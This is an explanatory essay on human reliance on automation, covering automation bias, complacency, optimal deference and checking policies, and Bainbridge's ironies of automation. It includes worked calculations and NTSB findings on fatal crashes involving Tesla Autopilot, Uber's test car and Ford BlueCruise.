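Reviewers may also follow a prediction more readily when it matches a stereotype of the person it concerns, which is called selective adherence. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in three experiments, introduced in VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?* Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. In the second experiment, 904 people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

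This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which had 1,345 civil servants as participants. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, so the participants may have been unusually alert to the problem.

Field evidence is also mixed. In Kentucky, Albright (2023) found that recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. In Allegheny County, workers' responses to the score did not noticeably widen racial gaps. Two reviewers with the same overall override rate can therefore treat groups very differently, which shows up only when somebody counts overrides separately for each group.

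### When always deferring is the best policy

These studies seem to contradict the experiments in which people followed wrong suggestions from a cockpit aid, a mammography program or a chatbot. Whether those people relied on the machine too much depends partly on how accurate they would have been without it.

Suppose an AI and a reviewer each answer the same yes-or-no question about a set of scans. The AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 75%, and their errors are independent.

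| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Reviewer wrong | 22.5% | 2.5% |

The reviewer and the AI disagree on 30% of scans, and the AI is right in three-quarters of those. A reviewer who has no further information about a disagreement should therefore side with the AI every time. Always deferring gives 90% accuracy, always keeping their own answer gives 75%, and picking at random between the two falls in between. Always deferring is thus the best policy, even though it catches none of the AI's errors. An experimenter who looked only at the AI's wrong answers would see this reviewer follow all of them and might conclude that the reviewer has severe automation bias.

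The same example shows how under-response reduces accuracy. The AI's answer has odds of nine to one of being right and the reviewer's has odds of three to one, so when they disagree, the AI is three times as likely to be right as the reviewer. In the model from the radiology study, a reviewer who gives the AI a weight of b treats its odds as 9 to the power of b, which is below the reviewer's own odds of 3 when b is less than one half. A reviewer with b at 0.6 is less sure of the AI than they should be but still defers to it every time. At 0.4, they override it in every disagreement, and accuracy drops from 90% to 75%.

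Overriding helps only if the reviewer can tell which disagreements they are likely to be right about. Suppose half the scans look clear-cut to the reviewer, who gets 95% of those and 55% of the rest right. Their overall accuracy is still 75%. If the AI is equally accurate on both halves and the reviewer overrides it only on the clear-cut scans, then out of 1,000 scans they fix 47.5 of the AI's 100 errors and spoil 22.5 right answers. Accuracy rises to 92.5%. The reviewer should override when their own answer is more likely to be right than the AI's, which here means being more than 90% sure. The successful bail judges seem to have had information that justified such confidence, while most of their colleagues overrode the algorithm without it.

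The threshold also depends on how bad each mistake is. If the reviewer sees a bleed that the AI didn't flag, and such findings are real one time in four, reporting it is still better when a missed bleed is more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

To show that people rely too much on a machine, a test has to compare their decisions with the best they could have made with the information they had. That requires measuring how accurate they are on the same cases without the machine, and how often they are right when they disagree with it. The test also has to establish whether they could have recognised the machine's errors in a reasonable amount of time, and count both the right suggestions they rejected and the wrong ones they accepted.

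The flight simulator experiment meets the most important of these conditions, because the students could easily check the aid against reliable gauges. The mammography trial had no readings without AI, so it can't show how much of the radiologists' reliance was excessive. Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists read the same X-rays with and without AI, so they could identify under-response.

The AI's error rate in the test also needs to match its error rate at work. If an experimenter plants enough errors to lower the example AI's accuracy to 70%, the reviewer is right in 56% of disagreements and should always keep their own answer. A reviewer who had learned to defer to a program with 90% accuracy would do badly in that test, even though deferring is the best policy at work.

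## Automation complacency: failing to watch a system that usually works

The radiologists, doctors and judges had a machine's suggestion to accept or reject, but someone who supervises a machine while it acts may have nothing to respond to for hours. They have to notice an error before they can correct it, and that depends on how closely they are watching.

Automation complacency means watching a system less closely than its possible failures call for. It describes how a person monitors over time, so an operator can be complacent through a whole shift in which nothing fails, whereas automation bias shows up in a particular decision. The two overlap in omission errors. For example, a student in Skitka's flight simulator who missed a gauge in the red zone may have been complacent because the aid usually announced such events. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*,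 Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate the two by the kind of machine error, using wrong advice to study automation bias and missing advice to study complacency. That works well in a laboratory, although people may also follow wrong advice because they have stopped checking.

Complacency also differs from trust, which is an attitude. A pilot who trusts an autopilot completely can still check it on schedule because the airline requires it, and an overworked pilot can neglect an autopilot they distrust. Boredom is a feeling that may lead to complacency, but busy people can be complacent too.

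### Not looking, and looking but still following

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and proposed that the two are overlapping results of how people allocate attention. A person with several tasks has to divide their attention, and a system that has worked well so far seems to need the least. They look at it less often, or look without taking in what they see. Usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages them to check even less. When the system does fail, they don't have the information they need to notice.

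The review found complacency in experiments where manual tasks competed with the automated one for people's attention. Competing tasks can't be the only explanation, because a later review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias among people with only one task, such as reading scans for cancer.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the *weak* form, people don't look at evidence that contradicts the machine, while in the *strong* form they look at it and follow the machine anyway. The authors say the weak form resembles complacency and may amount to negligence, whereas the strong form involves treating the machine as a higher authority.

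Their example of the weak form is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistakes.

For the strong form, they cite Rosbach and colleagues (2025), who asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts replaced their own figure with a conflicting one from the AI. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38, or 7% of all the estimates, as strong automation bias.

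However, an expert who is unsure of an estimate may have good reason to defer. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that reliance is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, no matter how confident the person feels. But the 38 bad changes alone can't show that reliance was excessive, and the 29 good ones nearly offset them.

A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) gives clearer evidence that people can consider the evidence themselves and still follow an AI's advice. Players saw another player's record and judged whether that person would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, only 6% chose to cooperate themselves, but 44% did when they were encouraged to by advice labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. These players had already considered the record, so a failure to look at it can't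 explain the change.

### Why people stop noticing

The oldest explanation is that attention fades. Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a pointer move around a clock face in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They noticed fewer double steps after about half an hour, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Watchers may perceive less over time, or they may perceive as well as before but wait for stronger evidence before reporting anything. According to an unsigned wiki entry, *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, Parasuraman (1979) found that perception itself declined only in tasks that strained memory and presented events rapidly.

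How closely people watch a system depends on its track record as well as on how long they have been watching. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system dealt with faults on the engine gauges. The system's reliability was constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others. People detected far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, apparently because they saw less reason to keep checking. This comparison tested the effect of steady reliability, so it doesn't by itself show that people check less as a machine gets better.

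Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags, and found that they missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare. The searchers looked at every image, so complacency in the sense of not looking can't explain the misses. People who seldom find anything may end each search sooner or demand more convincing evidence before reporting a target.

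Having too little to do may also be harmful. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that a person's attention capacity shrinks when the workload falls, so someone with an easy job has less attention available when the machine fails. This suggests that idle operators may need more tasks, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which competing tasks are the problem, suggests giving operators fewer. The right remedy probably depends on the job, and automation doesn't always make a job easier. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies of partial driving automation found an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

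Experience does not reliably protect people from complacency. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. This may be because experienced pilots have flown more flights on which nothing went wrong.

### Why a better machine's errors are harder to catch

As a machine improves, its errors become rarer, and that alone can lower the share a reviewer catches. A simple model from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, shows how this can happen.

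Suppose that each machine answer gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks. Wrong answers look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects any answer that looks more suspicious than some threshold. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread and all mistakes count equally, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is:

threshold = d/2 + ln((1 − e)/e)/d

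Here e is the machine's error rate and d is the gap between the average wrong answer and the average right one. Both the threshold and d are in standard deviations, with the threshold measured from the average right answer. As errors become rarer, the second term grows, so the reviewer should demand stronger evidence before rejecting anything. With d at 3, the results are:

| Machine's error rate | Share of errors missed | Share of right answers rejected | Errors missed per 1,000 cases |
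|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% | 33 |
| 10% | 22% | 1.3% | 22 |
| 1% | 51% | 0.1% | 5 |

This reviewer never gets tired and always uses the best threshold, yet misses half of the errors when the machine is 99% accurate. The best threshold changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If missing an error is 99 times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, the best threshold for reviewing the 99% accurate machine is the lower one in the first row. The reviewer would then miss only 7% of the errors but reject about 66 correct answers per 1,000 cases.

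The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. If d falls from 3 to 2 for the 99% accurate machine, the share of errors missed rises from 51% to 90%. The vigilance decrement and complacency would raise it further.

Even so, the total number of missed errors in the table falls as the machine improves. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an entry on an AI safety wiki, makes the stronger claim that a 99.99% reliable system can be worse than a 99% reliable one if its users become complacent. The weaker system makes 100 times as many errors, so if all errors are equally harmful, the better system can be worse only if users would catch more than 99% of the weaker system's errors. Drivers might do that when a car plainly drifts out of its lane, but the radiologists caught only between a fifth and a half of an AI's wrong mammogram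 grades.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic argument that monitoring a reliable machine is a job people can't do. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where computers control the process and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for the unusual conditions that the automation can't handle.
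2. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.
3. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching.
4. The alarm can fail too, and the operator won't monitor it effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time.

Adding a second alarm to watch the first only moves the problem, because someone would have to notice when the second one failed.

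Bainbridge also questions whether the operator is competent to check the computer. The plant uses a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

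The first argument is strong where failures are rare and the display is dull, although the half-hour limit comes from laboratory tasks and won't be the same for every job. The second argument is weaker because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, as when a driver sees that the car is heading for a barrier. Even a less accurate person can help if their errors differ from the machine's. Bainbridge's point applies best where the operator has the same information as the computer and less time to use it.

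Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a valve starts to leak, the controller may compensate by opening another one, so the readings stay normal until the leak is too large to correct. Even an attentive operator would see nothing unusual for most of that time. Bainbridge recommends that the automation report unusual movements in its own controls and fail obviously. She warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

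Operators don't always come to rely on the machine. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The operators may have been protecting their skills, which fade without practice.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If Bainbridge is right, operators should cope worse with a failure the more the machine has been doing for them. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested this by combining the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A medical system with little automation, for example, might only point out abnormal symptoms. At successively higher degrees, it would also suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and give the treatment itself.

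For each experiment, the researchers calculated how closely the ranking of the systems by automation matched their ranking by performance. The measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 when more automation always goes with better performance and −1 when it always goes with worse. The average was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. People's awareness of what was going on also declined with more automation (−0.29). Christopher Wickens, a co-author, calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

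Performance after failures seemed most likely to drop when systems went from helping people analyse information to choosing an action for them. A reviewer who gets a recommended treatment can approve it without thinking about what to do, which they would still have to do if they got only a diagnosis.

Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Five found that it was worse with more automation, two found no relationship, and two found a slight relationship in the opposite direction. The average relationship was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.031), but the p-value in a two-sided test would be about 0.06. The breakdowns were also complete, so people had to take over. The results are therefore better evidence of how well people resume a task than of whether they notice a subtle error while the system is still running.

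Most of the participants were novices doing simplified tasks, and professionals might behave differently. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning had become sceptical of such predictions after studying automation in simulated nuclear control rooms, as the title of their 2018 talk suggests, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*. They then tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator, and did not find the predicted trade-offs (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). In a response to another critic, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks are a poor basis for predicting how people will perform in a control room.

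Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that features of the simulation and the measures limit what can be concluded from this null result. A realistic study with few expert crews can easily miss a real effect, but experiments on novices can't show that the effect exists among experts. The control-room result is a good reason not to treat the lumberjack effect as a law. It doesn't show that professionals watch reliable systems closely enough, which would require measuring how they monitor.

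### When rare checks are the best policy

Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing a signal when poor design may be at fault. An operator has limited attention, and checking a reliable instrument takes time away from others that may need it more. Checking the reliable one rarely may therefore be the best policy, even though the operator will then miss some failures or find them late.

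A small calculation makes the objection precise. Suppose that faults start at an average rate of λ per hour and last until the operator finds them. Each check costs k in lost work, and an unnoticed fault costs D per hour. An operator who checks every T hours will find a fault after T/2 hours on average, so if faults are rare:

cost per hour = k/T + λ·D·T/2

The first term is the cost of checking and the second the cost of unnoticed faults. The total is lowest when:

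T = √(2k/(λ·D))

If each check takes one minute of work, a fault wastes 200 minutes of work for every hour it goes unnoticed, and faults occur once every 100 hours, the operator should check once an hour. If the machine improves so that faults occur once every 10,000 hours, the best interval becomes ten hours. A fault then goes unnoticed for an average of five hours instead of half an hour, but the total work lost to checks and faults falls from 2 minutes per hour to 0.2. An investigator who found after a fault that nobody had checked the machine for hours might well call the operator complacent.

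The calculation supports the objection only under three conditions. First, the operator has to know roughly how often the machine fails. A machine that fails once every 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing, so its operator could easily mistake it for a much safer one. Second, the operator has to count harm to other people in full. Third, there has to be time to find a fault before it does harm. If a car can leave the road within two seconds, checking the steering once a minute gives the driver almost no protection. The driver then needs to watch all the time, which the vigilance experiments suggest people do badly.

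*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares people's checking with a calculated optimum. The researchers modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People using constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, which fits complacency. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made their monitoring worse as they gained experience with a reliable system. In this model the best checking strategy was the same at every level of reliability, unlike in the calculation above, so whether an operator counts as complacent can depend on how the researcher sets the model's penalties.

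### Showing that an operator checked too little

A missed failure is weak evidence of complacency. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, describes critics' view that an investigator must show the operator looked at something less often than was optimal, and that the optimal rate is very hard to define. The operator may have looked often enough and failed to recognise a faint signal. Critics also say the word can label a failure without explaining it. According to Aerossurance, Britain's rail accident investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that they examined back to 2005. A factor that common does little to explain why one crew had an accident and another didn't.

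Better evidence would start with a record of what the operator checked before the failure, such as eye-tracking data or a log of which screens they opened. An investigator could then compare that record with a reasonable rate of checking, based on how often the operator could have expected failures, how much harm they would do, how quickly someone would have to react, and what other work the operator had. The failure must also have been visible to someone who looked. Jovchevski and colleagues count only evidence that a person with the expertise the role requires could have recognised as contradictory, and they exclude evidence that the operator could not practically get because of design or workload.

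Comparing people's performance with and without automation can help identify complacency, which Parasuraman and Manzey define partly as poorer detection of malfunctions than under manual control. But some decline may be acceptable if automation frees people to do other work. A more informative experiment would vary how much harm a failure causes. By the calculation above, operators should check about three times as often if a failure becomes ten times as harmful. Operators who knew about the change but checked no more often would not be weighing the time and effort of checking against its benefits.

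A record of checks can still overstate how much attention someone paid. Plants have long required operators to write down instrument readings at regular intervals to make sure they look at the instruments, but Bainbridge observed that people can copy the numbers without noticing what they are.

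## Fatal crashes under supervised driving automation

In a car with partial driving automation, the driver supervises a machine that is already acting, and may have only seconds to correct its errors. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, has examined several fatal crashes in such cars. Unlike the laboratory experiments, these investigations cover real failures, which the NTSB reconstructs from recordings of speed, braking and sometimes the driver's gaze.

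### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 2, partial driving automation, combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down behind slower traffic, with steering that keeps the car centred in its lane. The driver has to watch for hazards, notice when the automation fails, and take over. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), the SAE standard states that a Level 2 system can't recognise or respond to some events.

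Ford's version, BlueCruise, has a hands-free mode that works at up to 80 mph on approved highways, which cover 130,000 miles in North America according to WardsAuto. Drivers must still keep their eyes on the road, and a camera checks where they are looking. A second mode requires hands on the wheel and works at up to 113 mph on most roads with suitable lane markings.

Two other systems are meant to respond to hazards the driver misses. Forward collision warning sounds a chime and shows a message when it detects a hazard ahead. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond adequately. A Ford driver could switch off emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, but neither driver in the two Ford crashes had done so.

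### Mountain View and Tempe

In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's partial automation system, steered out of its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and into the wedge of road between the main lanes and an exit. It sped up and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. According to the NTSB, he had been playing a game on his phone and didn't correct the steering. The car's collision warning and emergency braking didn't respond to the barrier. Autopilot monitored the driver's engagement by the force he applied to the steering wheel, so he could look away from the road while using it.

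Five days earlier, an automated test car that Uber was developing had killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Uber paid an operator to sit behind the wheel and monitor the car. The software detected Herzberg several seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. The operator was looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up too late.

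Uber gave the operator little support. It had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had programmed that software to delay emergency braking briefly in case the alarm was false. It had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Like the Tesla driver, the operator failed to monitor the road, despite being paid to do so. The board named this failure as the probable cause, and Uber's weak oversight of its operators as a contributing factor.

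### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the limit. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries. Police found no signs that the Ford's driver was intoxicated.

Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. The emergency braking was on but never requested braking. The module that should have stored the readings from the car's forward sensors recorded nothing about the crash, so the NTSB couldn't establish whether the sensors had detected the Honda.

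The driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The road was straight and lit, and he had a clear line of sight to the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. The car's records allow a partial reconstruction of where he was looking:

| Time before impact | Driver's gaze |
|---|---|
| 29 seconds | An alert sounded after he had looked away for at least five seconds |
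| 8 seconds | A second alert sounded after he had again looked away for at least five seconds |
| Last 5 seconds | He looked at the screen for 4 seconds in total and at the road for 1 second |

The second alert came after he had looked away for at least five seconds, so he must have been looking elsewhere when the Honda first came into view. In the last five seconds, he glanced at the road three times, for 0.4 seconds or less each time. The investigators estimate that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

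A woman driving a Chevrolet by hand had come upon the same Honda and changed lanes to avoid it, by her estimate 5 to 15 seconds before the crash. The investigators concluded that a car in front had not hidden the Honda until the last moment, as happens in some crashes with stopped vehicles.

The design permitted hands-free driving at highway speed at night, when the car was poor at responding to stopped vehicles. It also counted the driver's brief glances at the road as attention, so he got no alert in the last five seconds before the crash.

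The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely from the navigation system. It attributed this distraction to overreliance on the automation. It named the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. The Honda's position also contributed. Nobody knows why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol level was nearly four times the Texas legal limit for driving.

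### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had apparently pulled up behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help. He was getting out of his car, and the driver of the Prius was standing beside it. Both died. The Ford was going 72.4 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

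The Ford's forward-sensor module did record this crash, though only from two seconds before impact. It first detected a moving vehicle ahead and to the right, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. It then detected nothing for more than a second, until it picked up the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 49 feet. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help, and never requested emergency braking.

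The driver, who was 23, had been drinking. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. Another test found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, which may have made the impairment worse. Twenty-six seconds before the crash, she received an alert to look at the road. The monitoring camera classified her as looking through the windshield in the final five seconds, but a still image from two seconds before impact shows her left hand near the top of the steering wheel, holding an object that resembles a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and the investigators could not examine the phone for other activity.

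Ford's design let her use BlueCruise at 27 mph over the limit. Ford had a version of cruise control that adjusts to posted speed limits, but BlueCruise didn't require it. That version was evidently off, since it can't be set to more than 20 mph over the limit. Even with it on, she could have driven at 65 mph. Hands-free mode also remained available in the work zone because the lanes were still wide enough to meet Ford's requirements.

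The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distracted, likely by her phone. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on and misuse of the automation. It also found that her speed and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise contributed to the crash.

### Why neither car braked

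Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind.

The difficulty is the low base rate of stopped vehicles. Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs and bridges for every stopped vehicle in its lane, and its sensors mistake one in 1,000 of those signs and bridges for a vehicle. Even if it detected every stopped vehicle, it would brake wrongly ten times for each time it braked correctly, a positive predictive value of about 9%.

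Emergency braking has no such cut-off at 65 mph, but it requires high confidence that there is a hazard. On the Mach-E, it needed the highest score on a confidence scale from 0 to 5, based on combined radar and camera data. In Philadelphia, the score for the Elantra was still 0 when the Mach-E hit it. The camera had detected no threat, so the late detection probably came from radar, which measures the speed of moving objects well but has trouble telling a stationary car from a bridge.

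Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake under most of the conditions present in these crashes, such as high speed and darkness. Safety organisations hadn't tested for such conditions. When these cars were built, American tests of emergency braking for a stopped vehicle went up to 25 mph and European ones to about 50 mph, and the Mach-E did well in both.

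Drivers had little chance of learning about these limits. The owner's manual said that emergency braking worked up to the car's maximum speed but warned that it might perform poorly at night. It did not specifically say that the cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

The emergency braking was therefore a poor backup for the cruise control. Both depended on the car's forward sensors and had trouble with the same hazard, so their failures were not independent. That left the driver as the only real safeguard against a stopped car on a fast road at night, a rare event that drivers don't expect.

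A federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 will require emergency braking to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the braking only has to activate. NTSB calculates that if a car going 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. NTSB cites a study that estimates the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. The standard would have required a car travelling at Philadelphia's 45 mph limit to stop in time.

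According to WardsAuto, Ford responded that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is compatible with the board's findings, which criticise how Ford designed the system and don't claim that a part broke. A car that ignores a stopped vehicle because its maker programmed it to has no defect in this sense. Accardi reports in *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* that even the most recent versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes, according to the NTSB.

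Ford's spokesperson also told WardsAuto that alcohol impairment was "a key factor in these incidents". The Ford's driver was impaired only in the Philadelphia crash. In San Antonio, the driver of the stopped Honda had been drinking. Ford was more precise in a statement quoted by Shepardson, which said that the Mach-E's driver was impaired in one of the two crashes. The federal road safety regulator had three investigations into BlueCruise pending at the time.

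### Complacency, alcohol and speed

A stopping-distance calculation helps to separate the effect of speed from that of inattention. A driver who recognises a stopped car takes time t to react and then brakes with deceleration a. From speed v, the distance needed is:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

The table assumes a reaction time of two seconds and hard braking at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity. The last column shows how long the driver can take, after the stopped car comes into view, to recognise that it is stationary and still stop in time.

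| Case | Clear view | Stopping distance | Time left to recognise the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 74.7 mph | 1,300 feet | 452 feet | 7.7 seconds |
| Philadelphia, as driven, 71 mph | 524 feet | 419 feet | 1.0 second |
| Philadelphia, 65 mph | 524 feet | 367 feet | 1.6 seconds |
| Philadelphia, at the limit, 45 mph | 524 feet | 217 feet | 4.7 seconds |

A driver could also steer around the obstacle, which may take less distance than stopping. But the Philadelphia figures assume an unobstructed view, and the Genesis may have blocked the view until it changed lanes. NTSB could not determine when that happened.

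In Philadelphia, even a sober driver watching the road would have had very little margin at 71 mph. The Genesis driver reacted in time to avoid the stopped cars, but lost control and hit the barriers. At the speed limit, an attentive driver would probably have had time to respond, and the car's emergency braking would have been more likely to help.

Alcohol and speed can explain much of this crash even without complacency. Impaired drivers also kill people in ordinary cars, and crashes involving alcohol impairment accounted for about 30% of American traffic deaths from 2020 to 2023. The investigators inferred overreliance from the way the driver seems to have held her phone and from the earlier alert. They never interviewed her and couldn't determine how well she knew the system. She plausibly used the phone because the car was steering, but she might have used it even if she had been driving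 by hand.

The case for complacency is stronger in San Antonio. The driver appeared sober, speed made little difference, and he had several seconds to recognise the Honda. There is also a record of where he was looking, the kind of evidence a finding of complacency needs. People look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too, but a driver who did so for half of a 30-second stretch would probably start to drift out of the lane and have to look up. Lane centring removes that prompt. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

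Some of his failure may still have come from how hard the hazard was to recognise. From a distance, a stopped car looks much like a moving one until it begins to grow in the driver's view, and traffic that night was sparse. In a laboratory study cited by the NTSB (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022), people watching brief clips of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained a hazard. Short glances like the driver's are therefore a poor way to find a rare hazard, even for someone who is trying. However, the Chevrolet's driver faced the same hazard and avoided it.

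The NTSB also found inattention or distraction stemming from overreliance in each of its earlier investigations of Level 2 crashes. This pattern suggests a real problem, but it doesn't explain why these drivers crashed when many others who look away do not. This is partly because a lapse is usually harmless unless it coincides with something the car can't handle. A shorter lapse might have been harmless in San Antonio, but the speed in Philadelphia left so little time to react that almost any lapse was dangerous.

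### Whether partial automation lowers crash rates

These investigations show how supervision can fail but not how often it does. The board selects serious crashes in which the automation was on, which leaves out drives in which the car braked properly or the driver took over in time. The investigated crashes could look the same even if partial automation prevented ten fatal crashes for every one it caused. Judging whether it makes driving safer requires a crash rate, such as crashes per mile driven with the system on, and a comparison with similar driving without it.

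American regulators have collected reports on a larger set of crashes since July 2021. Manufacturers must report crashes that meet certain criteria, such as a death or an airbag deployment, if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. The difference doesn't show that Teslas are more dangerous, because most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmit automatically, whereas Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from NTSB investigators.

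The reports also omit how many miles were driven with automation on. In 2017 the NTSB asked the regulator to require manufacturers to report this, and in 2026 it closed that recommendation as unmet. Even with mileage data, a fair comparison would have to match the type of road, the time of day, the traffic and the driver. For example, people use these systems mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

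The best population evidence in NTSB comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. In a 2024 study, Cicchino compared the crash rates of Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation to those of the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as collision warning and emergency braking. The cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates after she accounted for other differences, including headlight quality.

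This design sorts cars by their equipment, so unreported use of automation doesn't affect it. But it also counts crashes that happened while the system was off. If drivers used partial automation for only 20% of their exposure to crashes, and it prevented 30% of crashes while it was on, the overall rate would fall by just 6%. A study could easily miss a change that small in either direction. The cars also dated from 2013 to 2019, so they were older than the hands-free Fords.

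Other research that the board cites finds that collision warning and emergency braking reduce crashes. A buyer can get those features without automated steering, so their benefits aren't evidence for partial automation. In Associated Press' *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn't improve safety* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy describes hands-free systems as a convenience with no safety benefit, because drivers tend to watch the road less closely when the systems are on. The IIHS result fits her explanation, since inattention could cause about as many crashes as steadier driving prevents. It would also fit a system that neither caused nor prevented many crashes.

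## Monitoring drivers and reminding them to watch the road

Carmakers expect some drivers to stop watching the road, so most cars with partial driving automation have a driver monitoring system that reminds drivers to watch the road when they seem inattentive. Its sensors detect behaviour that usually goes with attention, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes pointed at the windshield. They can't measure attention itself, and a driver can do either of these things without paying attention.

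### What the sensors can get wrong

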